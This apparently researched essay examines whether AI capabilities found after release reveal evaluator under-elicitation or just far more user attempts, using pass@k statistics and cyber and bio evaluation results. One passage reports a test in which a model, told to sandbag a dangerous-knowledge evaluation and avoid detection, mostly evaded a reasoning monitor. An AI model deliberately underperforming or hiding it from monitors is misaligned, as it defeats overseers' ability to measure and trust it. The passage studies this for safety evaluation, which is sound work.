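# Do AI capabilities discovered after release show that evaluators missed them, or only that millions of users tried more often?

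## Testing before release and discoveries after it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Before a developer releases a new model, evaluators inside and outside the organization give it sets of questions or practical jobs, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol or breaking into a simulated company network, and score the results. After release, users occasionally get the model to do something the evaluators never saw it do. The evaluators may have done their job badly. But users also vastly outnumber evaluators, and if enough people try something that almost always fails, it will probably work for somebody.

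AI companies do much of the testing themselves. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its results in documents called system cards. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on September 3, 2026, also includes results from outside evaluators, among them the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. METR, another nonprofit evaluator, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Government bodies sometimes test models together, as AISI and its American counterpart did for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

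### What the results decide

A threshold is a level of ability, chosen in advance, at which the developer must act, usually by adding safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model counts as High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It counts as Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering without human involvement.

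OpenAI uses proxy tests for that, because testing it directly would mean making a pathogen. One proxy is a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, in which the model must select all the true statements from a list and no false ones. OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests for the High level, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. It fell short on all four current tests for the Critical level, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical in biology.

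So a developer takes extra precautions if the model passes the test, and relies on the model's failure when deciding to do without them.

Developers allow for this in part by taking precautions when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it stepped up the testing of its safeguards before it had a firm answer. One way a model can reach that level is by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI later judged that Astra does reach it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same practice in biology, where several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological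 weapons.

### Elicitation, and why a failure proves less than a success

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use, the number of tries and sometimes further training. It can change scores a good deal. AISI caps each of its smaller hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over the years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under that cap. It was less reliable on the sixth, but solved that one every time too when AISI lifted the cap.

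Retries have a similar effect. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security firm Irregular, describes testing the model on ten long simulated attacks. Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it succeeded at least once on nine of the ten. The average is a guide to what a user should expect from a single attempt, while the count of nine is closer to what the model can do.

Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI trains its models to decline some questions about dangerous biology, and the raw score doesn't distinguish refusing from not knowing. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 questions about hands-on laboratory know-how, below the 80% threshold. Counting every refusal as correct raises the score to 90%. OpenAI reports both scores and cautiously goes by the higher one, though the model's real ability presumably lies somewhere in between.

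Under-elicitation means measuring less capability than competent evaluators would have found with the same model and budget. If evaluators had the budget for only ten attempts, made them well and saw ten failures, they did not under-elicit in this sense, even if an eleventh attempt would have worked.

That example depends on success being more conclusive than failure. Breaking into a network once proves that a model can do it, whereas ten failures establish only that ten attempts failed with those prompts, tools and budget. Ten failures do make a success rate of one half very hard to believe, since a model with that rate would fail ten times running only about once in a thousand. But they barely count against a rate of one in twenty, because a model with that rate would fail ten times running about 60% of the time. OpenAI accepts the point in the Astra card, where it calls its evaluations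 "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and lists things that might reveal more, including other prompts, longer runs and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose).

A model can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. In April 2026 AISI tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to take over one of them, "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If the true success rate were 30%, three attempts would all fail about a third of the time. The model never completed the second range, "Cooling Tower", which is about attacking industrial control systems. AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck in the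 ordinary IT sections of the range. Its performance was also still improving at 100 million tokens, when AISI ended each attempt.

A model might also fail on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it underperformed deliberately in its real evaluations. But the possibility of deliberate failure is another reason to trust a model's successes more than its failures, since a model cannot choose to succeed at something beyond its ability.

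Successes do need one check, on whether the task measured what it was supposed to. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks that exposure to old vulnerabilities in training may have inflated the score. On one task, the model received the description and the fix for a flaw, failed to exploit it, and got in through a different flaw it recalled from memory. The attack worked, but it didn't show that the model could exploit the flaw it was given, which was the skill the task was meant to measure.

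### The size of the tests and the size of the public

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Documents from 2026 describe tests of about that size. The four High-level biology tests in the Astra card contain 646 questions in total. For ExploitBench, OpenAI counted the best results from five attempts at each of 41 vulnerabilities, or 205 attempts in all. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges, of which Astra solved 86.

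Evaluators make far fewer attempts when each one is long and expensive. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts per range. In AISI's newest test, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models took over the institute's hardest network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 such runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI also noted in the system card that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis of how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning. It did not complete the part of that analysis in which the model worked as an agent.

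Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT users were sending more than 3 billion messages a day in August 2025. ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview that OpenAI's Adam Fry gave to the newsletter Big Technology. If each user still sends about as many messages as before, the total is roughly 5 billion a day. Even the 2025 figure amounts to more than four million messages a day for each of the 646 biology questions.

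Messages are a poor unit for long agent tasks, so comparing tokens may be fairer. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI said that its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute. Ten attempts at an AISI range, at up to 100 million tokens each, use at most a billion tokens, which the API processes within four seconds.

These ratios overstate the public's advantage on any one task. Most messages have nothing to do with virology or browser exploits, and it is hard to estimate how many amount to an attempt at a given task. The public also uses models with their safeguards on. Evaluators of dangerous abilities often work without them, as AISI did in the Zero Energy test, so they may well get more out of each attempt than users do.

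Still, a gap this wide can matter even when the testing is sound. Jones and colleagues distinguish two ways an evaluation can miss something that later appears in deployment. Users may ask for different things from the evaluators, or ask in ways that are more likely to work, which statisticians call distribution shift. Users may also ask for the same things in the same ways, but far more often. If evaluators draw *m* queries from a pool and the public later draws *n* from the same pool, with *n* many thousands of times larger than *m*, an outcome that is rare enough will probably be missing from the first batch and present in the second. Their example is instructions for making chlorine gas, which a model is more likely to provide at least once if it receives more requests. They were writing about unwanted behaviour that a model usually avoids, but the same arithmetic applies to a difficult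 task that a model usually fails.

### When the system itself has changed

A post-release discovery occurs when a released model succeeds at something its evaluators had not seen it do. Comparing users' results with the evaluators' is fair only if both groups used the same model, and often the models differ slightly.

Mythos Preview is the clearest case. About a month after the April results, AISI reported that the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. But AISI had tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the model, so these results don't show whether the April testers missed something or what the April version could have done with more tries or better prompts. AISI notes that later iterations of one model can change capability estimates without a new release. A model's name may not identify the version tested, and OpenAI warns in the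 Astra card that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it launched.

New tools raise a similar problem. On September 29, 2026, less than four weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI describes them as built on existing capabilities, and the underlying model may be the same. But if a dot does something that nobody saw Astra do in testing, the product around the model could be part of the reason. Further training is a clearer change, since a fine-tuned model is no longer the model the evaluators tested.

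Some of what users add doesn't change the system, though. Users write their own prompts and scripts and connect their own tools, and so do evaluators. A workable rule is to count a set-up as part of the method if the evaluators could have put it together when they ran their tests. A success with such a set-up can fairly be compared with their work. If the set-up depends on an update or a product that did not exist yet, the success is no evidence about how well they tested. Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it changes the model, but evaluators can sometimes do it themselves. A fine-tuned model's success cannot show that the original would have succeeded with more tries.

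In the remaining cases, a user succeeds with an unchanged model at a task where no evaluator saw it succeed. The user may have had a better method, tried something nobody had tested, or been the lucky one among many people who tried. These explanations can look the same from the outside, so a reported success may not show whether evaluators missed an ability they should have found or millions of users only tried more often.

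## The argument from the number of attempts

The case that users were only lucky rests on four premises, and any of them could be false.

1. Users make far more relevant attempts than evaluators. An attempt is relevant if it could have produced the success in question. ("What counts as an attempt when millions of people use a model" tests this premise.)
2. The per-attempt success rate is small but not zero. This rate is the probability that a single attempt at the task, made in a stated way, succeeds. ("How the chance of a success grows with repeated attempts" tests it, and deals with rates that vary between tasks.)
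3. Someone recognizes a success and reports it. ("Which successes are recognized and reported" tests this.)
4. At that success rate, evaluators working competently would probably have seen nothing. ("Correcting a discovery for the number of attempts" tests this against measured rates. "Forecasting results at public scale from small tests" asks whether evaluators could have predicted a success without seeing one, and "Whether evaluators should be expected to match the public's search" asks how much searching competence requires.)

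If all four hold, the discovery does not by itself show whether the evaluators made an error. Their test may have been careless even if a careful one would also have missed the capability.

### The calculation with one success rate

The simplest version of the argument assumes that every attempt has the same probability of success, *p*, whoever makes it. It also assumes that attempts are independent, so one failure does not change the next attempt's chance of success. Evaluators who make *m* attempts then see no success with probability (1 − p)^m, and users who make *N* attempts get at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

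Suppose the model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, so that *p* is 0.00001. The evaluators make 500 attempts and the users make a million. The evaluators will see no successes 99.5% of the time, and they would have to repeat their whole test about 200 times to expect one. The users can expect ten successes, and the probability that they get none is about 1 in 22,000. So the users will almost always find an ability that the evaluators missed, even though the evaluators did nothing wrong.

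Now suppose *p* is 0.05. Evaluators who made 100 attempts would see no successes just 0.6% of the time, and with 500 attempts the probability falls below one in 100 billion. If a user's prompt works one time in twenty, the number of attempts cannot be the reason the evaluators saw nothing. They must have approached the task differently or never tried it.

Other success rates, with the same 500 and one million attempts, give these results:

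| Success rate per attempt | Evaluators see nothing | Users succeed at least once | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 99.995% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.95% | 63% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.995% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | nearly 100% | 61% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | nearly 100% | 0.7% |

The difference in the number of attempts easily explains a discovery after release only if *p* falls within a certain range. For the evaluators to have at least a 95% chance of missing the capability and the users at least a 95% chance of finding it, *p* must be between roughly 3 in a million and 1 in 10,000. More users would lower the bottom of this range, because they could find rarer successes, but would not change the top. The evaluators' chance of missing the capability depends only on *p* and *m*, so even a billion users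 would not make 500 failures in a row any more likely at a rate of 1 in 100.

Premise 3 also affects the calculation. If people recognize and report only one success in ten, a success rate of 1 in 100,000 leads to an average of one report per million attempts. The probability of at least one report in a million attempts then drops from nearly 100% to 63%.

The expected number of successes is easily confused with the probability of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) confuses them in a footnote about a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output each time. The footnote correctly gives an average of one harmful output a day, but it also gives the probability of at least one as approximately 1, when it is about 63%. The average is still one because some days bring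 two or three harmful outputs, while about 37% of days bring none.

The assumption of independence is more worrying. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies query volume by failure rate in the same way, and calls the result a first-order approximation that leaves out correlated, adaptive and adversarial use. Users copy prompts from each other, and half a million users pasting in the same bad prompt would add much less to the search than half a million users each trying their own idea.

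### Where the argument comes from

Nobody seems to have published all four premises together as an argument about capabilities, so the argument has to be assembled from parts, most of which come from research on misbehaviour.

Jones and colleagues come closest to this argument when they point out that scale alone can expose what a small test misses. Their formula is more general than the one above because it allows each query a different probability of producing the behaviour. The probability of seeing the behaviour at least once is one minus the product of the probabilities that each query does *not* produce it. This covers most of premises 1, 2 and 4. But they aim to help developers predict failures before release, and they don't discuss whether anyone deserves blame for missing one.

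Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI make a similar point about their own tests in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They write that this largely replaces the problem of coverage with the problems of sampling enough conversations and spotting misbehaviour in them. They also note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of 1 million. If every conversation had the same chance of producing the failure, the simulation would miss it about 90% of the time. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites both this work and that of Jones and colleagues as recognizing that testing has trouble with rare, severe behaviour.

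There is good evidence that misbehaviour often occurs at low but nonzero rates. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When it answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

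It is less clear how far this applies to capabilities. A model that usually refuses to explain something may still be able to explain it, so repeated sampling only has to get past the refusal. But a model that lacks a skill may have a success rate of zero, or one so low that no realistic number of users would see a success.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, do apply the arithmetic to capabilities. They use pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which has the same formula as the one for users above. They apply it to mathematics and programming problems and to attacks on a model's safeguards, and note that predicting success over huge numbers of attempts matters to companies with hundreds of millions of daily users. They study how to make such predictions from a small sample, but do not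 ask what a late success would show about the evaluators.

Recent work in mathematics gives a more direct example of successes that a single attempt can miss. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem and a formal check of every solution. The success rate was 3%, but this is an average over problems, some of which may be hopeless, so it isn't the rate for any one of them. In additional runs, the AI resolved two of the conjectures in only one of three attempts. If the true rate for each of those two is near one in three, an evaluator who tried it once would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing the solution.

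The same experiment shows why evaluators don't just make more attempts. At $300 each, 500 attempts at a single problem would cost $150,000. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, spent about $1,000 having an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They put the cost of an Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler at about $20,000. They say it isn't feasible to repeat such experiments hundreds of times.

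Software companies have the same difficulty with bugs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, estimate what share of users will run into a defect that beta testers never saw. They divide the number of defects that appear in exactly one report by the total number of reports, which on average gives an overestimate. If 500 reports included one such defect, the estimate would be 0.2%. Most developers would be pleased with that rate, but it could still mean that 2,000 of every million users run into a defect the testers missed.

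### Three explanations for the same discovery

The volume explanation holds that users succeeded only because they made more attempts than the evaluators. The evaluators tried the same task with methods just as good, and the success rate was too low for them to see anything. (A method here means the prompt, tools and procedure with which someone makes an attempt.)

The under-elicitation explanation is that evaluators tried the task but used worse methods than they could have. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a clear, though now old, case. In CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organizes its work. The model exploited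 71% of the bugs with a single attempt at each, and all of them with several attempts. Retries can't explain the jump from 5% to 71%, though they may explain the last 29 percentage points.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the improvement partly to letting the model use tools and reason step by step. It uses the case to warn that if a developer releases a model without much elicitation, somebody may later find a technique that reveals that its safeguards are insufficient.

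*The Elicitation Game* also treats late discoveries as a reason for better elicitation. It cites numerous cases in which people drew out a model's hidden capabilities, sometimes long after its release, and the work researchers have since put into elicitation methods. This reasoning makes sense if the discoverers found better methods. If they only tried more often, better elicitation might still be worth having, but the discoveries would not be evidence that the earlier methods were poor.

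Perhaps the evaluators never tried the task at all. Then *m* is zero, and they would miss the ability even if the model succeeded every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model might later fail, and the same must be true of the ways it might succeed. Whether the omission was a mistake depends on the task. Evaluators of hacking ability can hardly be blamed for not testing whether a model can restore a damaged medieval poem, but they would need to justify leaving out a standard kind of attack.

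People often conflate these explanations. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a company's evaluation as a lower bound that outsiders may exceed with "a better harness, more compute, or different intuitions". A better harness (scaffolding) suggests under-elicitation if the company could have built it. More compute can allow more attempts. Different intuitions might lead someone to a task the evaluators never considered, or to a better prompt for a task they did consider. These differences matter a great deal to anyone judging the evaluators, though not much to the paper's argument that a company cannot bound what others will get out of its model.

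Some discoveries also fit both explanations in part. The public may find a prompt that works one time in twenty only after trying 100,000 others. The number of attempts then explains how somebody found the prompt, but not why it works so often. I would call this under-elicitation only if competent evaluators could have been expected to find the prompt with their own budget. As a rough guide to what such a budget can achieve, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a testing team of 100 full-time contractors could outmatch the likely pool of lone terrorists, but not the whole open-source community.

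### Why the discovery alone cannot decide between them

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds in favour of the first explanation by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The evaluators saw no success and the users did. Under the volume explanation, with the numbers used earlier, the probability of this outcome is 99.5%. For under-elicitation, suppose that the evaluators' prompt never works, while 100 users each make one attempt with a better prompt that works 5% of the time. The evaluators are then certain to fail, and the probability that at least one user succeeds is 99.4%. If the evaluators never tried the task, and users make a million attempts with a success rate of 1 in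 100,000, the probability is 99.995%. These probabilities differ by less than 1%, so someone who thought under-elicitation twice as likely as the volume explanation before seeing this evidence should still think so afterwards.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about attacks on a model's safeguards. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models, its result doesn't help distinguish them. A high success rate is useful evidence that a model is unsafe only if the rate would have been lower for a safe model.

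These numbers were picked to make each explanation fit. Someone who favors the volume explanation may have no idea what *p* was. Suppose it could be anywhere from 1 in 10 billion to certainty, with each power of ten equally plausible. The evaluators would then miss and the users succeed only about a third of the time, because over much of that range either both groups fail or both succeed. A rival explanation that made this outcome certain would make it three times as likely as the volume explanation does. But the rival also has unknowns, such as how much better the users' method was and how many of them used it, so it wouldn't make the outcome certain either. The ratio need not be exactly 1, but I doubt that a bare report of success could often move it far.

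The same discovery can be strong evidence of what the model can do. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model can produce some output with the hypothesis that no method can get the model to produce it. If a checking procedure wrongly confirms a success one time in 100, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by 100.

A test that finds no harmful output is stronger evidence against a high harm rate than against a low one. Kaur illustrates this with a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful output. The result favours a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14, but it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

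Kapoor and colleagues observe that when the probability of success is low, a single success may show that a task is feasible but give little idea of what to expect from a typical attempt. They recommend also reporting the effort behind a success, for example as a success rate per dollar or pass@k.

The number of attempts behind a post-release discovery is usually unknown. The user who succeeded may not remember how many times they tried, and won't know how many other people tried and failed. The evaluators' records can at least show whether they attempted the task and which methods they used. To tell whether the evaluators had bad luck or a bad method, someone also has to measure how often the user's method works, which is the purpose of a replay test.

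## How the chance of a success grows with repeated attempts

The calculation with one success rate treats every task as equally hard. But a model may solve one programming problem nine times in ten, another once in 200 attempts and a third never, and both evaluators and users try many different tasks. When rates vary this much, rare successes still accumulate, but more slowly than the simple formula predicts, so a longer search can find many that a shorter one misses.

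### Pass@k and how to estimate it

Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. If the attempts are independent and share a success rate *p*, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its average over a set of tasks is also called coverage, because it is the share of the tasks one can expect to solve with *k* attempts at each.

Evaluators don't know *p*, so they have to estimate pass@k from results. They could make exactly *k* attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success, but that count would depend heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used a better method to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They made 200 attempts at each problem in order to estimate pass@k for values of *k* up to 100. If *n* attempts at a task include *c* successes, their estimate is

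pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt failed. Suppose that ten attempts include two successes and *k* is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 56 of those groups contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Each group is itself a fair sample of five attempts, which makes the estimator unbiased: over many repetitions it is right on average.

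Putting the measured rate of 2/10 straight into the simple formula gives 67%, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. On a single task, its result is too low on average, because underestimating *p* lowers the result by more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

The estimator only works for *k* up to *n*. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that *n* attempts per task do not determine pass@k for any larger *k*, even with an unlimited number of tasks, which makes forecasting from a small test difficult. If all *n* attempts at a task fail, the estimate is zero for every *k* up to *n*, whether the task is impossible or only hard.

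Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, depends on the number of attempts. For one of their models it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, because more randomness makes the attempts more varied and only one of them has to work. Evaluators who tune a model for its single-attempt score may therefore choose a temperature that works poorly over many attempts. If users then succeed at a higher temperature, part of their success comes from the better setting, not only from more attempts.

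### What retries have added

With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 short programming problems. With 100 attempts it solved 70.2%.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on five sets of tasks: school-level word problems, harder competition mathematics, formal proofs, competitive programming, and real software bugs from the code-sharing site GitHub. On the first four, two versions of Meta's Llama 3 made 10,000 attempts at each problem. Every attempt at a problem started afresh from the same prompt, so attempts differed only through randomness in the model's word choices. Each attempt at a software bug involved a long exchange with code-editing tools, so the researchers limited the model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, to 250 attempts per bug.

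Coverage rose steadily on all five. DeepSeek's model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Some very weak models gained proportionally more. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the competitive programming problems with 10,000 attempts. Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, went from 0.27% to 57% on the competition mathematics, though some of its correct answers were probably guesses, since only the final answer was scored.

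Those models are long out of date, but retries still help current ones. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 office and customer service tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, had a single-attempt success rate of 51.7%. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but only 11% every time.

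In *CUA-SWE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 29 game-programming tasks in September 2026. In one task, picking up a single item in a platform game wrongly moves the counter from 0/2 to 2/2. The model has to play the game, find the fault and fix the code without breaking anything else. Astra had solved 11 of the 29 tasks after one attempt, 17 after two and 18 after three.

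Much of the jump from 11 to 17 after one retry is luck, because Astra's first attempts went unusually badly. Over all three rounds it succeeded 50.6% of the time, or on 14.7 tasks per round. The unbiased estimator ignores the order of the rounds, and it gives 14.7, 17.3 and 18 as the expected numbers of tasks solved after one, two and three attempts. Astra needed no retries for ten of those 18 tasks, which it solved every time.

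Models with similar single-attempt scores can also gain different amounts from retries. On *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 tasks about repairing security flaws, four leading models scored within three percentage points of each other on single attempts. Over four attempts at each task, Astra solved 182 tasks at least once, 138 of them every time. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 at least once, 132 of them every time. Even DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose single-attempt score was 6.6 points below Astra's, solved two more tasks than Astra at least once.

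The same thing can happen when only the harness changes. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares harnesses on 300 question-answering tasks, with 128 attempts at each, and finds that the harness with the best average accuracy was not the one that solved the most tasks at least once. Even a precise single-attempt score is a poor guide to what users will get out of a model by trying repeatedly.

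### Why one task and an average behave differently

Chen and colleagues give three example problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. In ten attempts, Codex would almost certainly solve the first problem at least once, and would have an 84% chance of solving the second and a 5% chance of solving the third. In 100 attempts, it would almost certainly solve the second too, but would still have only a 39% chance of solving the third.

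Each further attempt multiplies a problem's failure rate by a constant (0.1 for the first problem, 0.83 for the second and 0.995 for the third), so each rate falls exponentially, but the average over the three does not. It is 64% after one attempt, 37% after ten and 20% after 100, so the first nine retries remove 27 percentage points and the next 90 remove only 17. Once the two easier problems have almost certainly been solved, the average depends almost entirely on the hardest one.

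With only three problems, the average eventually falls exponentially as well, at the rate of the hardest problem. With a large set of tasks, there may always be harder ones left. Brown and colleagues had noticed that a power law, in which the quantity is proportional to *k* raised to a fixed power, often fitted their curves, but they did not explain why. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained it in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

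Suppose someone makes *k* attempts at every task. The probability that all *k* attempts fail is about 1 in 22,000 for a task with a success rate of 10/*k*, and about 90% for a task with a success rate of 0.1/*k*. So the tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts are roughly those with success rates below 1/*k*.

How fast the unsolved share shrinks then depends on how many tasks have very low success rates. If the share of tasks with rates below *x* is proportional to x^b when *x* is small, then the share with rates below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), which is a power law. Each task's failure rate still falls exponentially, but the average falls more slowly because harder tasks make up more of it as *k* grows.

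Schaeffer and colleagues prove an exact version of this. If the density of success rates near zero is C·p^(b−1), the average failure rate for large *k* approaches C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. They also prove the converse under mild conditions. If the average failure rate follows a power law, the success rates must have this density near zero. If no task has a success rate below some floor above zero, the average failure rate does not follow a power law, because it falls at least as fast as it would if every task were at the floor.

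In results that Brown and colleagues collected from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with repeated attempts, while the average across problems followed a power law. Similar curves appear when people repeatedly try to get past a model's safeguards.

### An example with a 5% average

The Beta distribution describes how rates between 0 and 1 are spread, with two parameters that set its shape. If the success rates of a set of tasks follow Beta(0.5, 9.5), the average rate is 5%, but few tasks are close to it. About a third have rates below 1%, about one in nine has a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 4% have rates above 20%.

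For this distribution, the share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts at each is a product of *k* fractions:

9.5/10 × 10.5/11 × 11.5/12 × …

Each fraction is the average chance that the next attempt fails on a task nobody has solved yet. It starts at 95% and rises because the easy tasks are solved first. By the 101st attempt it is 109.5/110, so the remaining tasks have an average success rate of about 0.45%, less than a tenth of the original 5%.

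About 29% of the tasks remain unsolved after 100 attempts, and about 3% after 10,000. If every task had the same 5% chance of success on each attempt, only 0.6% would remain unsolved after 100.

Suppose evaluators make 100 attempts at each task and users make 10,000, with the same model and the same prompt. The evaluators leave 29% of the tasks unsolved and the users leave 3%, a gap of about 26 percentage points. In a set of 200 tasks, users would solve about 52 that the evaluators hadn't, even if nobody made an error. A hundred attempts per task is also a fairly large number for an evaluation. If the evaluators made only ten, as AISI did on its cyber ranges, they would leave 69% unsolved.

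The example depends on the shape of the distribution as well as the average. Other Beta distributions with the same 5% average give quite different results:

| Attempts per task | Unsolved if every task has a 5% rate | Beta(2, 38) | Beta(0.5, 9.5) | Beta(0.1, 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 63% | 69% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 7.7% | 29% | 66% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 9.6% | 52% |
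| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.001% | 3.0% | 41% |

The first parameter is the power law's exponent, *b*. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that when the failure rate falls exponentially, halving it always takes the same number of extra attempts, whereas under a power law it takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts in total. That is four times as many if *b* is 0.5, and about 1,000 times as many if *b* is 0.1.

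A small *b* therefore means that everyone needs many attempts to find new successes, but users may still have many left to find. In the last column, going from 100 attempts per task to 10,000 solves another 24% of the tasks. The gain is only about 8 points for Beta(2, 38), because 100 attempts already solve nearly all the tasks. Extra attempts can add the most later discoveries when many tasks are hard but solvable.

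These figures assume that users spread their attempts evenly over the tasks, which they certainly don't. The public may never attempt a task that only the evaluators care about.

### Why the simple formula overstates what retries add

Using the average success rate as *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* overestimates the expected coverage whenever the tasks differ in difficulty and *k* is at least 2.

If a model never solves one task and solves another 10% of the time, its average success rate is 5%. In a hundred attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve the second task at least once and never solve the first, so coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once, is 50%. Applying the simple formula, 1 − (1 − p)^100, to the average rate gives 99.4%.

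The general result is an instance of Jensen's inequality. If θ is a task's success rate and E stands for the average over tasks, then

E[(1 − θ)^k] ≥ (1 − E[θ])^k.

The left side is the true share of tasks left unsolved, and the right side is the share given by the simple formula. As Bay and Yearick put it, the textbook curve is an upper bound and not a prediction. The two sides are equal only if every task has the same rate (or *k* is 1), and spreading the rates further apart without changing their average can only widen the difference. Plugging an average over different tasks into the formula therefore overstates the chance of success, whereas Chen and colleagues warned of the opposite bias, in which plugging in a noisy estimate for one task understates it on average.

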